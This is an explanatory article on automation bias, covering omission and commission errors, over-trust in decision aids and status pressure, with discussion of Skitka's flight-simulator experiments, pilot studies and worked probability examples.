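# Over-trust in AI systems and status pressure as causes of omission and commission errors

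## Errors of omission and commission, over-trust and status pressure

A decision aid is any system, from a simple alarm to an AI model, that monitors, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include cockpit warning systems, alerts in hospital prescribing software, and chat assistants that suggest a diagnosis. People usually decide better with a good aid than without one, but they also make two kinds of error more often. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

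One cause of both errors is over-trust, the belief that an aid is more reliable than it is, or that it is reliable in more cases than it is. Another is status pressure, the pull to comply or stay silent because of another party's rank, expertise or institutional backing. A person under status pressure may know that something is wrong.

### The two errors and the origin of the terms

A driver makes an omission error if they stop looking in the mirror while reversing because the proximity sensor is silent, and then hit a low post that the sensor cannot detect. A driver makes a commission error if they follow a navigation app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

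*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The vocabulary comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, used the term "automation bias" for what they saw in people working with automated cockpits. In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or mental shortcut, often works because the aid is usually right. But Skitka concluded in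 *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five later experiments, that aids engineers introduce to reduce human error may create new types of error and new opportunities for it.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out a wider set of terms for how people handle automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and it covers both omission and commission errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance.

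Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If one operating hour in a thousand contains a real fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy hours, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army, treated it as established that operators often under-use aids and often over-rely on them. A remedy that only lowers trust can therefore replace misuse with disuse.

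### Misses, false alarms and "all normal"

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of how an observer or a device tells events from non-events, distinguishes misses from false alarms. An alarm misses an event if it stays silent while the event occurs, and gives a false alarm if it sounds when there is no event. These are the aid's errors, and the person using it makes an omission or commission error only if they fail to correct them. A miss can lead to an omission error, and a false alarm can lead to a commission error.

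The alarm threshold a designer sets affects how many opportunities a user has to make omission and commission errors. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task while an imperfect alert monitored a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The two-level version of the alert, which either signalled a conflict or stayed silent, classified 80 aircraft, 46 of which were true conflicts. It performed as follows at the two thresholds.

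| Threshold | Conflicts flagged | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Correct silences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 75% |
| Prone to false alarms | 42 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 75% |

Both settings are equally accurate, but the neutral one gives the pilot ten chances to make an omission error and the other only four. Users also adapt to the mix of false alarms and misses. Wickens and Colcombe use Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking a silent alarm as a sign that all is well. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), and frequent misses reduce reliance. An alert that rarely misses frees people to attend to other tasks, but when it does miss, nobody is looking at the raw data.

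An aid that wrongly reports "all normal" can cause an error that is hard to classify. The aid failed to flag a problem, which suggests omission, but the person also accepted a false statement, which suggests commission. Meyer's analysis shows why the two are hard to separate, because even an aid's silence conveys information.

The most consistent rule classifies the error by what the person had seen. A radiologist who reads "no abnormality", glances at the scan and never sees the nodule has made an omission error. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow but dismisses it because of the "normal" result has made a commission error, because they had seen the contrary evidence. Researchers who instead count every accepted "normal" as following wrong advice will record more commission errors from the same behaviour, so omission and commission rates are hard to compare across studies with different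 scoring rules. These cases matter because automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians.

Omission errors are also distinct by definition from omission bias, a term from moral psychology for preferring harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. Parents show this bias when they refuse a vaccine because they would feel worse about a rare side effect than about the disease. Omission bias involves a choice between options the person can see, whereas in most omission errors the person never sees that there is a choice. The two can overlap when somebody notices a problem, finds no alert to justify stepping in, and lets it continue. Skitka examined roughly the opposite tendency, an "action bias" towards doing something rather than nothing, as a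 rival explanation for commission errors, in which people carry out wrong instructions.

### Over-trust, over-reliance, complacency and automation bias

In Lee and See's model, trust is an attitude that rests on beliefs about the aid and shapes the intention to use it. People act on that intention only as far as time, workload and other constraints allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which trust "guides – but does not completely determine".

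Lee and See define over-trust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. A researcher can look for its cause by asking users how often they think the system is right and comparing their answers with its record. Over-reliance is the behavior of depending on the system when it is wrong.

A user can be right about an aid's average accuracy and still over-trust it on a particular kind of task. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe how closely a person's trust follows the strengths and weaknesses of a system's parts. When specificity is low, trust attaches to the system as a whole. Specificity is hard to achieve with general-purpose AI, whose capabilities the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled with some simpler-looking tasks, such as counting the objects in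 an image. Someone who has watched such a system solve a hard problem would naturally expect it to solve an easy one, but it may not.

Over-reliance can also occur without over-trust. A nurse with forty patients may follow an alert she half doubts because she has no time to check it. In Skitka's simulator experiment, participants rated the aid as less accurate than it was and still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be correct. Conversely, a technician who believes that a scanner never fails may still catch its errors because the rules require a manual count every time.

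A complacent operator checks an automated system less often than its known failure rate warrants, which usually leads to an omission error. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, several tasks compete for their attention, and their shift is nearly over. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that explains both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

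Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it can lead to both omission and commission errors. Many writers use the term more loosely. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it means a tendency to over-trust automated suggestions, which treats the belief as part of the behaviour. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises people favouring a system's output despite contradictory information. This describes commission errors well but excludes most omission errors.

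Using the term "over-trust" loosely makes it harder to choose a remedy. Accurate information about an aid's failures should help users who hold a false belief about the aid, but it will change little for users who hold a true belief and lack the time to act on it.

### Status pressure

People can defer to a senior colleague as they defer to an aid in the examples so far. Suppose a consultant orders ten times the usual dose of a drug. The junior nurse suspects a clerical error, but gives the injection because consultants know more and do not like questions. She has followed a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence, as the driver did at the no-entry sign. Suppose instead that the consultant's plan overlooks the patient's allergy. A trainee notices but waits for someone senior to mention it, and the problem goes unaddressed because no one senior does.

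The authority gradient is the difference in rank or perceived standing between members of a team. It affects who challenges whom, and a steep gradient makes it risky to challenge someone of higher standing.

Over-trust and status pressure act at different points in Lee and See's chain. Over-trust distorts what a person believes, while status pressure can leave the belief intact but stop the person from acting on it, so that the trainee knows about the allergy and says nothing. Asking the person privately afterwards would often distinguish the two, because someone who over-trusted will say they thought the advice was right.

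Over-trust and status pressure are not always easy to separate, because rank is also evidence of accuracy. Consultants are right more often than trainees, and a trainee who concludes "the consultant must have seen something I have not" has changed her belief because of status. An experimenter can separate status from accuracy by holding the quality of the advice constant and changing only who appears to give it.

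A machine can also have status. If a hospital requires doctors to justify in writing every departure from an aid's recommendation, but not their compliance, the aid has the institution's authority behind it, however accurate the doctors think it is. Lee and See also report evidence that people respond to computers socially. Dominant users tended to prefer directive phrasing, such as "you should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred a tentative "perhaps". The effect does not simply mirror that of rank, since a commanding tone that worked like rank would probably influence submissive users most.

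### Counting gains and losses

An aid can raise a person's overall accuracy and at the same time make that person much worse at catching the aid's own errors. Let a be the share of cases in which the aid is right. Let q1 be the person's accuracy in those cases, and q0 the person's accuracy in the cases where the aid is wrong. The quantity q0 is the catch rate, the share of the aid's errors on which the person still reaches the right answer. Then

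total accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0.

In an invented example, a person working alone is right in 80% of cases. With an aid that is 90% accurate, she is right in 95% of the cases where the aid is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Her total accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points higher than when she works alone. But if the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest, she would have got 80% of them right alone, so using the aid has halved her accuracy on those cases.

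Over 1,000 cases, she would make 200 errors alone. With the aid, she makes 45 errors instead of 180 on the 900 cases where it is right, and 60 instead of 20 on the 100 cases where it is wrong. The aid therefore prevents 135 errors and causes 40. Her total falls to 105, so the aid is a success by that measure, but the total doesn't show that the 40 patients or passengers affected by the added errors are different people from the 135 who benefited.

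*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. If both kinds of case are equally error-prone without alerts, these figures imply that the software reduces errors overall as long as it is correct in more than about 60% of cases. A system could easily exceed that threshold and still do serious harm in the cases where it is wrong.

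The formula also shows why overall accuracy measured in a laboratory can mislead. Experimenters often need many wrong recommendations to measure q0, so a is lower for their participants than it would be for users in practice. Overall accuracy then has to be recalculated for the real mix of cases. People may also check more, or less, when errors are common, so q0 itself may differ in practice.

### Whether deferring to the aid is irrational

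The invented example is a problem for anyone who wants to call this behaviour a bias. Had the person copied the aid every time, her catch rate would have been zero, but her total accuracy would have been 90%, slightly better than the 89.5% she achieved by thinking for herself. Deferring to a source that is right more often than oneself is sensible, even though it produces some errors. On this view, the commission errors are an expected result of following a good rule, and the word "bias" adds only blame. The same defence applies to the nurse who follows a consultant.

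An aid's average accuracy is a poor guide once evidence about the particular case is available. Suppose an aid that is right nine times in ten reports an engine fire, while a separate gauge that is right 99 times in 100 shows a normal engine. Suppose also that the two instruments err independently and that fire and no fire were equally likely beforehand, an assumption that favours the aid. The aid's report favours fire by 9 to 1, and the gauge's reading favours no fire by 99 to 1. Combined, they give odds of fire of 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%. A pilot who shuts down the engine because the aid is "90% accurate" disregards the more accurate instrument. Participants in Skitka's experiment had even more reason to trust the other instruments, because the experimenters told them that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid could fail.

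This applies to a person who has seen the contrary evidence. Whether a person should have looked for it depends on how much effort looking takes. If an aid has accuracy a, a check exposes a share s of its errors, an uncorrected error causes a loss L, and the check takes effort c, measured in the same units as L, then checking is worthwhile when (1 − a)·s·L is greater than c. With a 90% accurate aid and a check that exposes 80% of its errors, the check is worthwhile if the effort is less than 8% of the loss from an error. A glance at a gauge easily meets that threshold. With a 99.9% accurate aid, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and a check that takes an hour may well not meet it.

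The objection is therefore strong when the aid is excellent or when checking its answer takes as much work as producing one, but weak when the evidence that would expose the error is already on the screen. It also assumes that people stop deferring to an aid once it performs worse than they do, which is not always true. Wickens and Colcombe cite findings that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid when its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

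### Why the unaided baseline matters

People also miss things when they work without AI. If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a tumour, this doesn't prove that the system caused the radiologist's error, because the tumour may have been nearly invisible. The halved catch rate in the invented example depends on an assumption about how well the person would have done alone on the same cases. If she would have solved only 45% of them alone, a catch rate of 40% with the aid is a small loss. The assumption needs testing because an aid may well fail on the cases that people also find hard.

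Skitka's experiment compared a group that had an imperfect monitoring aid with a group that had none, looking at the events the aid failed to announce. The group with the aid missed far more of them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used the same kind of comparison. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without alerts, and they missed more at every level of task complexity. Most of the missed errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal.

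Commission errors are harder to compare with a baseline. Skitka points out that they are logically possible only when there is an aid to follow, so her unaided group had no commission rate, and she treated the aided group's rate as descriptive. In diagnosis or prescribing, measuring how often people working alone reach the same wrong answer partly solves this problem, since only the excess among aided people can be attributed to the aid. For status pressure, the matching comparison is with the same wrong instruction from a colleague of equal rank, or with no instruction at all.

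With a baseline of this kind, researchers can establish that the aid or the senior person caused the error, but not whether people followed the advice because they believed it, were short of time or were afraid of giving offence. To determine the reason, researchers also have to find out what people thought of the advice when they followed it.

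## Students in a flight simulator with an imperfect monitoring aid

In the first of the five experiments in Skitka's NASA report, 80 undergraduates flew a simple desktop flight simulation for course credit, half with an automated monitoring aid and half without. The aided students did better overall but much worse on the events the aid got wrong. The other four experiments were meant to find the causes of such errors and ways to reduce them.

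### The task and the aid's twelve failures

The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. In another, a square travelled across a map, and each time it reached a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the button for that colour, as if reporting a position by radio. A third showed gauges that moved constantly but rarely left their normal range. If one gauge entered its red zone, the student pressed that gauge's button. If three did at once, the student pressed a reset button. After ten seconds without a response, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed. The fourth showed messages from the aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them.

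After two five-minute practice runs, each student flew eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds, with 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six it stayed silent, so the student could make an omission error. On another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so the student could make a commission error. Skitka spread both kinds of failure evenly over map events, single-gauge events and three-gauge events.

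The experimenter told the aided students that the aid could fail but the other instruments could not, and afterwards all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Real operators rarely have this certainty, because the instruments they check an aid against may also be faulty.

### Gains on ordinary events and losses on failures

The table gives each group's average number of correct responses. For the six silent events, this is six minus the average number missed.

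| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. Overall, the aided students caught 47% of the twelve failures.

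The unaided students' score of about six on the wrong-instruction events comes from subtracting their other scores from their total. A perfect score is suspicious because they responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. Skitka probably credited them with all six because they received no instructions and so could not follow a wrong one. The scoring of the silent events was also lenient, since any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button, whereas an ordinary event required the right one.

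This difference in scoring suggests that the aid helped mainly by telling students which button to press, while making them less likely to look at the gauges. Unaided students noticed 97% of the six silent events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones. If the six were typical, unaided students noticed nearly every event and lost most of their points by pressing the wrong button.

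The overall result depends on how often the aid fails. It added 11.18 correct responses over 88 ordinary events, or 0.127 per event. It cost 6.19 over the twelve failures, or 0.516 per event, so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four ordinary events. If the aid fails on a share f of events and people behave as they did here, the advantage disappears when

0.127 × (1 − f) = 0.516 × f,

which gives f ≈ 0.20. In the experiment the aid failed on 12% of events, so it was still worth having. At a failure rate above 20%, the students would have done better without it.

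Each silent failure of the aid led to an average of 0.38 fewer correct responses, and each wrong instruction led to about 0.65 fewer. These losses would cancel out the aid's benefits at a failure rate of about 25% if every failure were silent, or about 16% if every failure were a wrong instruction.

These break-even points are rough. The variance in Skitka's analysis implies a 95% confidence interval for the overall gain of about 0.5 to 9.5 events, so the true break-even rate could be anywhere from barely above 12% to well above 20%. The estimates also depend on the lenient scoring. If unaided students were only 82% accurate on the twelve failures, as they were on ordinary events, the break-even rate would rise to about 27%, although stricter scoring would probably lower the aided students' result as well.

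*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal paper on the experiment, states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with an imperfect aid. That is true of the twelve failures, but the NASA figures show the reverse for all 100 events. The NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 of the six, which is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% is probably a slip, because it is the share of wrong instructions that the students followed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account based partly on an interview with Skitka, correctly reports that 41% of unflagged events were missed and that the commission error rate was 65%.

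### Low trust and high reliance

After the flights, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct. The true figure for both was 94%. Together, the students' estimates imply that the aid failed on about a third of events. If it had failed that often, students who behaved the same way would have given about eight fewer correct responses per 100 events than students with no aid.

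These students relied too much on the aid even though they trusted it too little, so over-trust cannot explain the average student's errors. They also cannot have thought the aid more reliable than the gauges, since they all remembered that the gauges were always right.

Trust could still have played a part in two ways. The students gave their estimates at the end, and they may have trusted the aid more during the early flights. Trust also varied between students, and Skitka examined whether the more trusting ones made more errors. The text of the NASA report contradicts its own table here. The text says that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the table shows negative correlations between errors and the students' estimates of how often the aid failed. Students who gave higher estimates of the share of wrong instructions tended to make fewer omission errors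 (r = −0.35) and commission errors (r = −0.44). The correlations were weaker for estimates of how often the aid missed events (−0.32 and −0.28). Students who trusted the aid more therefore tended to make more errors, the opposite of what the text says.

This does not prove that trust caused the errors, because checking the gauges may have caused the distrust. A student who checked them would have noticed the aid's wrong instructions and then estimated a higher failure rate.

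Errors correlated most strongly with handing over responsibility. Students rated how far they agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility", in one statement about the gauges and one about the map. Those who agreed more made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). A student can hand a job to an aid without thinking it especially good at that job. Students who agreed more that the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors (r = 0.44 for omission, 0.59 for commission), although the aid did improve accuracy for the group as a whole.

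Here too the direction of cause is uncertain. Students answered after flying, and someone who had followed the aid for an hour might well describe this as off-loading responsibility, so the statements may measure reliance in different words. They do fit one explanation that Dzindolet and colleagues take from earlier work by Mosier and Skitka, that people may follow an aid because they feel less responsible for a shared task. The other two explanations are that following the aid saves mental effort and that people regard it as an authority.

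The explanation based on authority is the closest to status pressure. Aviation Today gives it some prominence, describing computers as decision-makers that people see as smarter than themselves. None of Skitka's experiments tested this explanation, because none varied the aid's apparent status.

It is also unclear whether the aided students were saving effort. If they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. Aided and unaided students rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort. Low motivation cannot explain the result either, since the unaided students were working for the same course credit and missed almost nothing.

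### Pairs, training and a prompt to verify

In her second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person, better training or a reminder on the screen would reduce the errors. Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 flew alone and 96 worked in pairs. All had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, this time over four flights. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

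Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often perform familiar tasks better when others are present, but they also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in a group as they did alone.

Pairs did no better than lone pilots on either kind of error. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events, or 31%. If two students each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so pairs would miss about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size. The second student therefore did not work as an independent check. The multiplication problems probably explain part of this. Differences in rank can hardly explain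 it, because chance decided who flew, although the label "co-pilot" may have discouraged some students from speaking up.

Each crew received one of three kinds of training. In the normal training, the experimenter told the students they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. In the second kind, she told them they must check every instruction. In the third kind, students had the same requirement and were also taught that people tend to over-rely on aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Separately, half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

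Only the training about the two errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Crews with that training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under normal training and 3.31 when told that they must check. This is a third fewer than under normal training, but still 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt made no difference. It appeared beside both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't show which ones needed checking.

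*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, concludes that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The averages in the NASA report are also for commission errors. Some accounts of this work mistakenly say the training reduced omission errors instead.

The evidence for the training is weaker than the NASA report suggests. Skitka gives an F value of 12.80 for the effect of training on commission errors. F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and a large value is unlikely to arise by chance. But the averages and standard deviations printed beside it, with 32 crews per type of training, imply an F of about 3.8. That still supports the conclusion that training about the errors probably beat normal training, but not that it beat the simple instruction to check everything, because a gap between 2.59 and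 3.31 could easily be chance.

Training may have failed to reduce omission errors because they are harder to prevent than commission errors. When the aid prompts a student to press the button for a particular gauge, the student knows where and when to look. When the aid misses an event, the student gets no cue. To catch the event, the student has to keep scanning every gauge and the map while steering, even though the aid was supposed to take over that scanning.

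### Three scenarios with both sources in view

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and given their reading too little weight. Skitka calls the first explanation "short-circuited analysis" and the second "discounting". To tell them apart, she wrote three scenarios that stated the contrary evidence in the text, so participants could not overlook it. If participants still preferred the computer, they must be discounting the other source.

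In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. Skitka varied whether the nearest airport was close or far, and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, each 90%, 80% or 50%. Parts of her report give the top level as 99%.

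Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, so students showed no overall preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was.

Individual averages clustered around +0.33 and −0.33. Skitka saw this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. A simpler explanation is that both clusters could consist of students who always followed the more reliable source and differed only in how they broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would choose it 12 times out of 18, for an average of exactly +0.33. Choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

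The car and reactor scenarios tested the rival explanation, an action bias. In the simulator, the aid usually recommended an action when the gauges indicated none or a different one, so students who simply preferred to act would have followed the aid. In the car and reactor scenarios, Skitka had the computer recommend action for half of the participants and the gauges indicate it for the other half.

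The car scenario put 69 students on a city highway late at night. One source indicated that the engine had no oil pressure and was overheating, so the driver needed to stop at once, while the other showed nothing wrong. Students again had no overall preference for the computer (average −0.01). They tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop, but only when they could do so in a safe neighbourhood rather than a dangerous one.

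In the reactor scenario, 61 students acted as shift supervisors at a nuclear power plant. The computer and the gauges disagreed, with one indicating that the core was overheating and the other that everything was normal. An emergency shutdown would leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours. The average preference for the computer was again close to zero (0.04). When the computer indicated overheating, the average was +0.36, meaning that students followed the computer in 68% of choices. When the gauges indicated overheating, the average was −0.38, and students followed the gauges in 69%. Students chose to shut down about equally often whichever source indicated overheating. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

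At least some of this preference for action was probably sensible caution, although Skitka regards it as less rational than following the more reliable source. Following the more reliable source is not always right when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the odds of overheating are 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%. A supervisor who faces a 31% chance of releasing radioactivity has good reason to accept a few hours without electricity. Likewise, stopping a car in a safe street is a minor inconvenience compared with ruining the engine.

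A preference for action also cannot explain all of the commission errors in the simulator. Skitka notes that students who knew to press the reset button in a three-gauge event would press a different button if the aid told them to. Pressing either button was an action, so a preference for action gave them no reason to choose the wrong one.

### The case for a failure to check

Participants in all three scenarios used the gauges sensibly once they had read them. Skitka therefore concluded that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges. On this view, people make omission and commission errors for much the same reason. They leave the monitoring to the aid and do not look for other evidence.

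Skitka found this encouraging because she thought the problem would be very hard to fix if people saw contrary evidence and dismissed it. If they merely fail to look, designers can make the other instruments as noticeable as the aid's messages, or build systems that require operators to consult several sources before they decide.

Two experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues give the idea some indirect support. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In the first experiment, they saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. Their estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. In the second experiment, students judged each photograph before they saw the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers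 or the detector's on ten randomly selected photographs. Of those told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on an aid when they see its answer first and under-use it when they have already made up their minds. This would make sense if people who see the aid's answer early don't examine the evidence themselves. However, the comparison is loose because students in the first experiment could change their answer on every photograph, while those in the second made a single choice about payment. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 also does not by itself demonstrate over-reliance, since anyone who gives a useful detector any weight will make more errors when it is wrong than when it is right.

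Skitka's own second experiment fits the failure-to-check explanation less well. If students made commission errors because they did not check, an order to check every instruction or a reminder next to each one should have reduced those errors. Neither had a significant effect. Students may have ignored the order, in which case failure to check could still explain the errors, but ordering students to check would not be an effective remedy. Or they may have glanced at the gauges without taking in the readings.

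The scenarios do not show which of these possibilities is right, because they removed most of what made the simulator difficult. People who weigh evidence sensibly when reading a scenario may still dismiss it during a busy flight. Participants read a short text, with no joystick to control and no gauge about to return to normal. They had to pass a comprehension check before choosing, so Skitka could be sure that they knew what each source recommended. Each question then gave them two percentages, which made it easy to just pick the larger. They had also never worked with the computer they were reading about. In the simulator, the aid had usually been right dozens of times before it gave a wrong instruction, and this experience may change how people interpret a gauge as well as whether they look at it.

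The participants were also students with ten minutes of practice, no flying experience and nothing to lose if the simulated aircraft crashed. Professional pilots know their instruments far better and have much stronger reasons to check them, but they have also spent years with automation that almost always works. Aviation Today describes a separate set of flights in which nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, so professional experience does not remove commission errors.

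Skitka recorded only which buttons the students pressed, not what they looked at beforehand, so the experiment cannot show whether students who followed a wrong instruction had looked at the contrary evidence.

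## Airline pilots and process controllers: whether people look at contrary evidence

Two other sets of experiments give more direct evidence than Skitka's of what people do before they follow a wrong instruction. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots and then asked them to explain their decisions. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology made people click to see each reading, so the log recorded which readings each person had opened before acting.

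### The false engine-fire message

The pilots in the 1998 study flew "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. According to Aviation Today, the study used simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Mosier and colleagues gave the pilots opportunities for both kinds of error. In some events, the automation failed without an alert. In another, EICAS, the display that monitors the engines and alerts the crew, gave a false warning of an engine fire.

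While the pilots prepared for the flights, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Almost all of them still shut down the engine in response to the false message. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut down the engine.

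The shutdown was therefore a mistake by the pilots' own standard, and the evidence against a fire was strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fire was as likely as not beforehand, the message favours a fire by 99 to 1, and each of the five other indicators would miss a real fire one time in five. If the indicators err independently, five normal readings reduce the chance of a fire to about 3%. Indicators that share a sensor would provide less evidence, but a pilot who reads all five still has far more evidence than a pilot who reads one message.

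In the pilots' defence, hesitating over a real fire is dangerous. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe American Airlines flight 1400, whose engine caught fire as it climbed out of St Louis in 2007. The crew interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times, once to tell the flight attendants that they were turning back. Investigators concluded that the delay in steps such as cutting off the engine's fuel contributed to failures in other systems. A pilot who remembers cases like this may prefer to shut down the engine before checking whether the fire is real. But the pilots in the simulator did not defend that policy when they had time to think about it.

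An earlier study led by Mosier came closer to having an unaided baseline, because it compared paper checklists with electronic ones that sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. According to Aviation Today, 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with electronic ones. The magazine doesn't report the number of crews. Four in each group would be enough to produce those percentages, and a difference of one crew against three could easily be chance.

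Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how pilots handled in-flight icing with and without an aid. One version of the aid only identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, while the other also recommended a response. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that both versions improved the pilots' decisions when the information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with the aid did worse than pilots without one, mainly because they followed the aid even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The decline was greater with the version that recommended a response.

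### Phantom memory

Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots in the 1998 study described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there, which the researchers called phantom memory. A pilot who shut down the engine might recall other signs of a fire, although everything except the message had been normal.

A pilot might form the memory by glancing at an instrument and seeing what the message had led him to expect. Or he might not look at all, and later remember what normally happens in an engine fire as if he had seen it. Either way, he would believe he had confirmed the fire before acting, which would explain how the same pilots could shut down the engine and then write that a message alone was not enough.

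Phantom memory makes it hard to find out from interviews why a person followed wrong advice. A pilot who believes he saw confirming evidence will report that he checked. He may also learn nothing from the episode, since as far as he knows he followed the correct procedure.

Mosier's later article *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* argues that pilots in modern cockpits need to establish coherence, meaning that all the information in front of them fits together, before they can rely on it to be accurate about the outside world. This takes analysis, whereas pilots of older aircraft could depend more on intuition. Phantom memory is an obvious hazard here, because the pilot's mental picture is coherent only after he has added the missing pieces himself.

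### Accountability and the second pilot

Some pilots in the 1998 study flew under instructions meant to make them feel accountable, but the instructions had no significant effect on performance. Mosier and colleagues then found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues. Those pilots also made fewer errors.

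This second result is a correlation, because the experimenters did not control which pilots felt accountable. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Cross-checking during the flight could also have led pilots to describe themselves as accountable afterwards. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results of the planned one, which raises the chance that the correlation is a coincidence.

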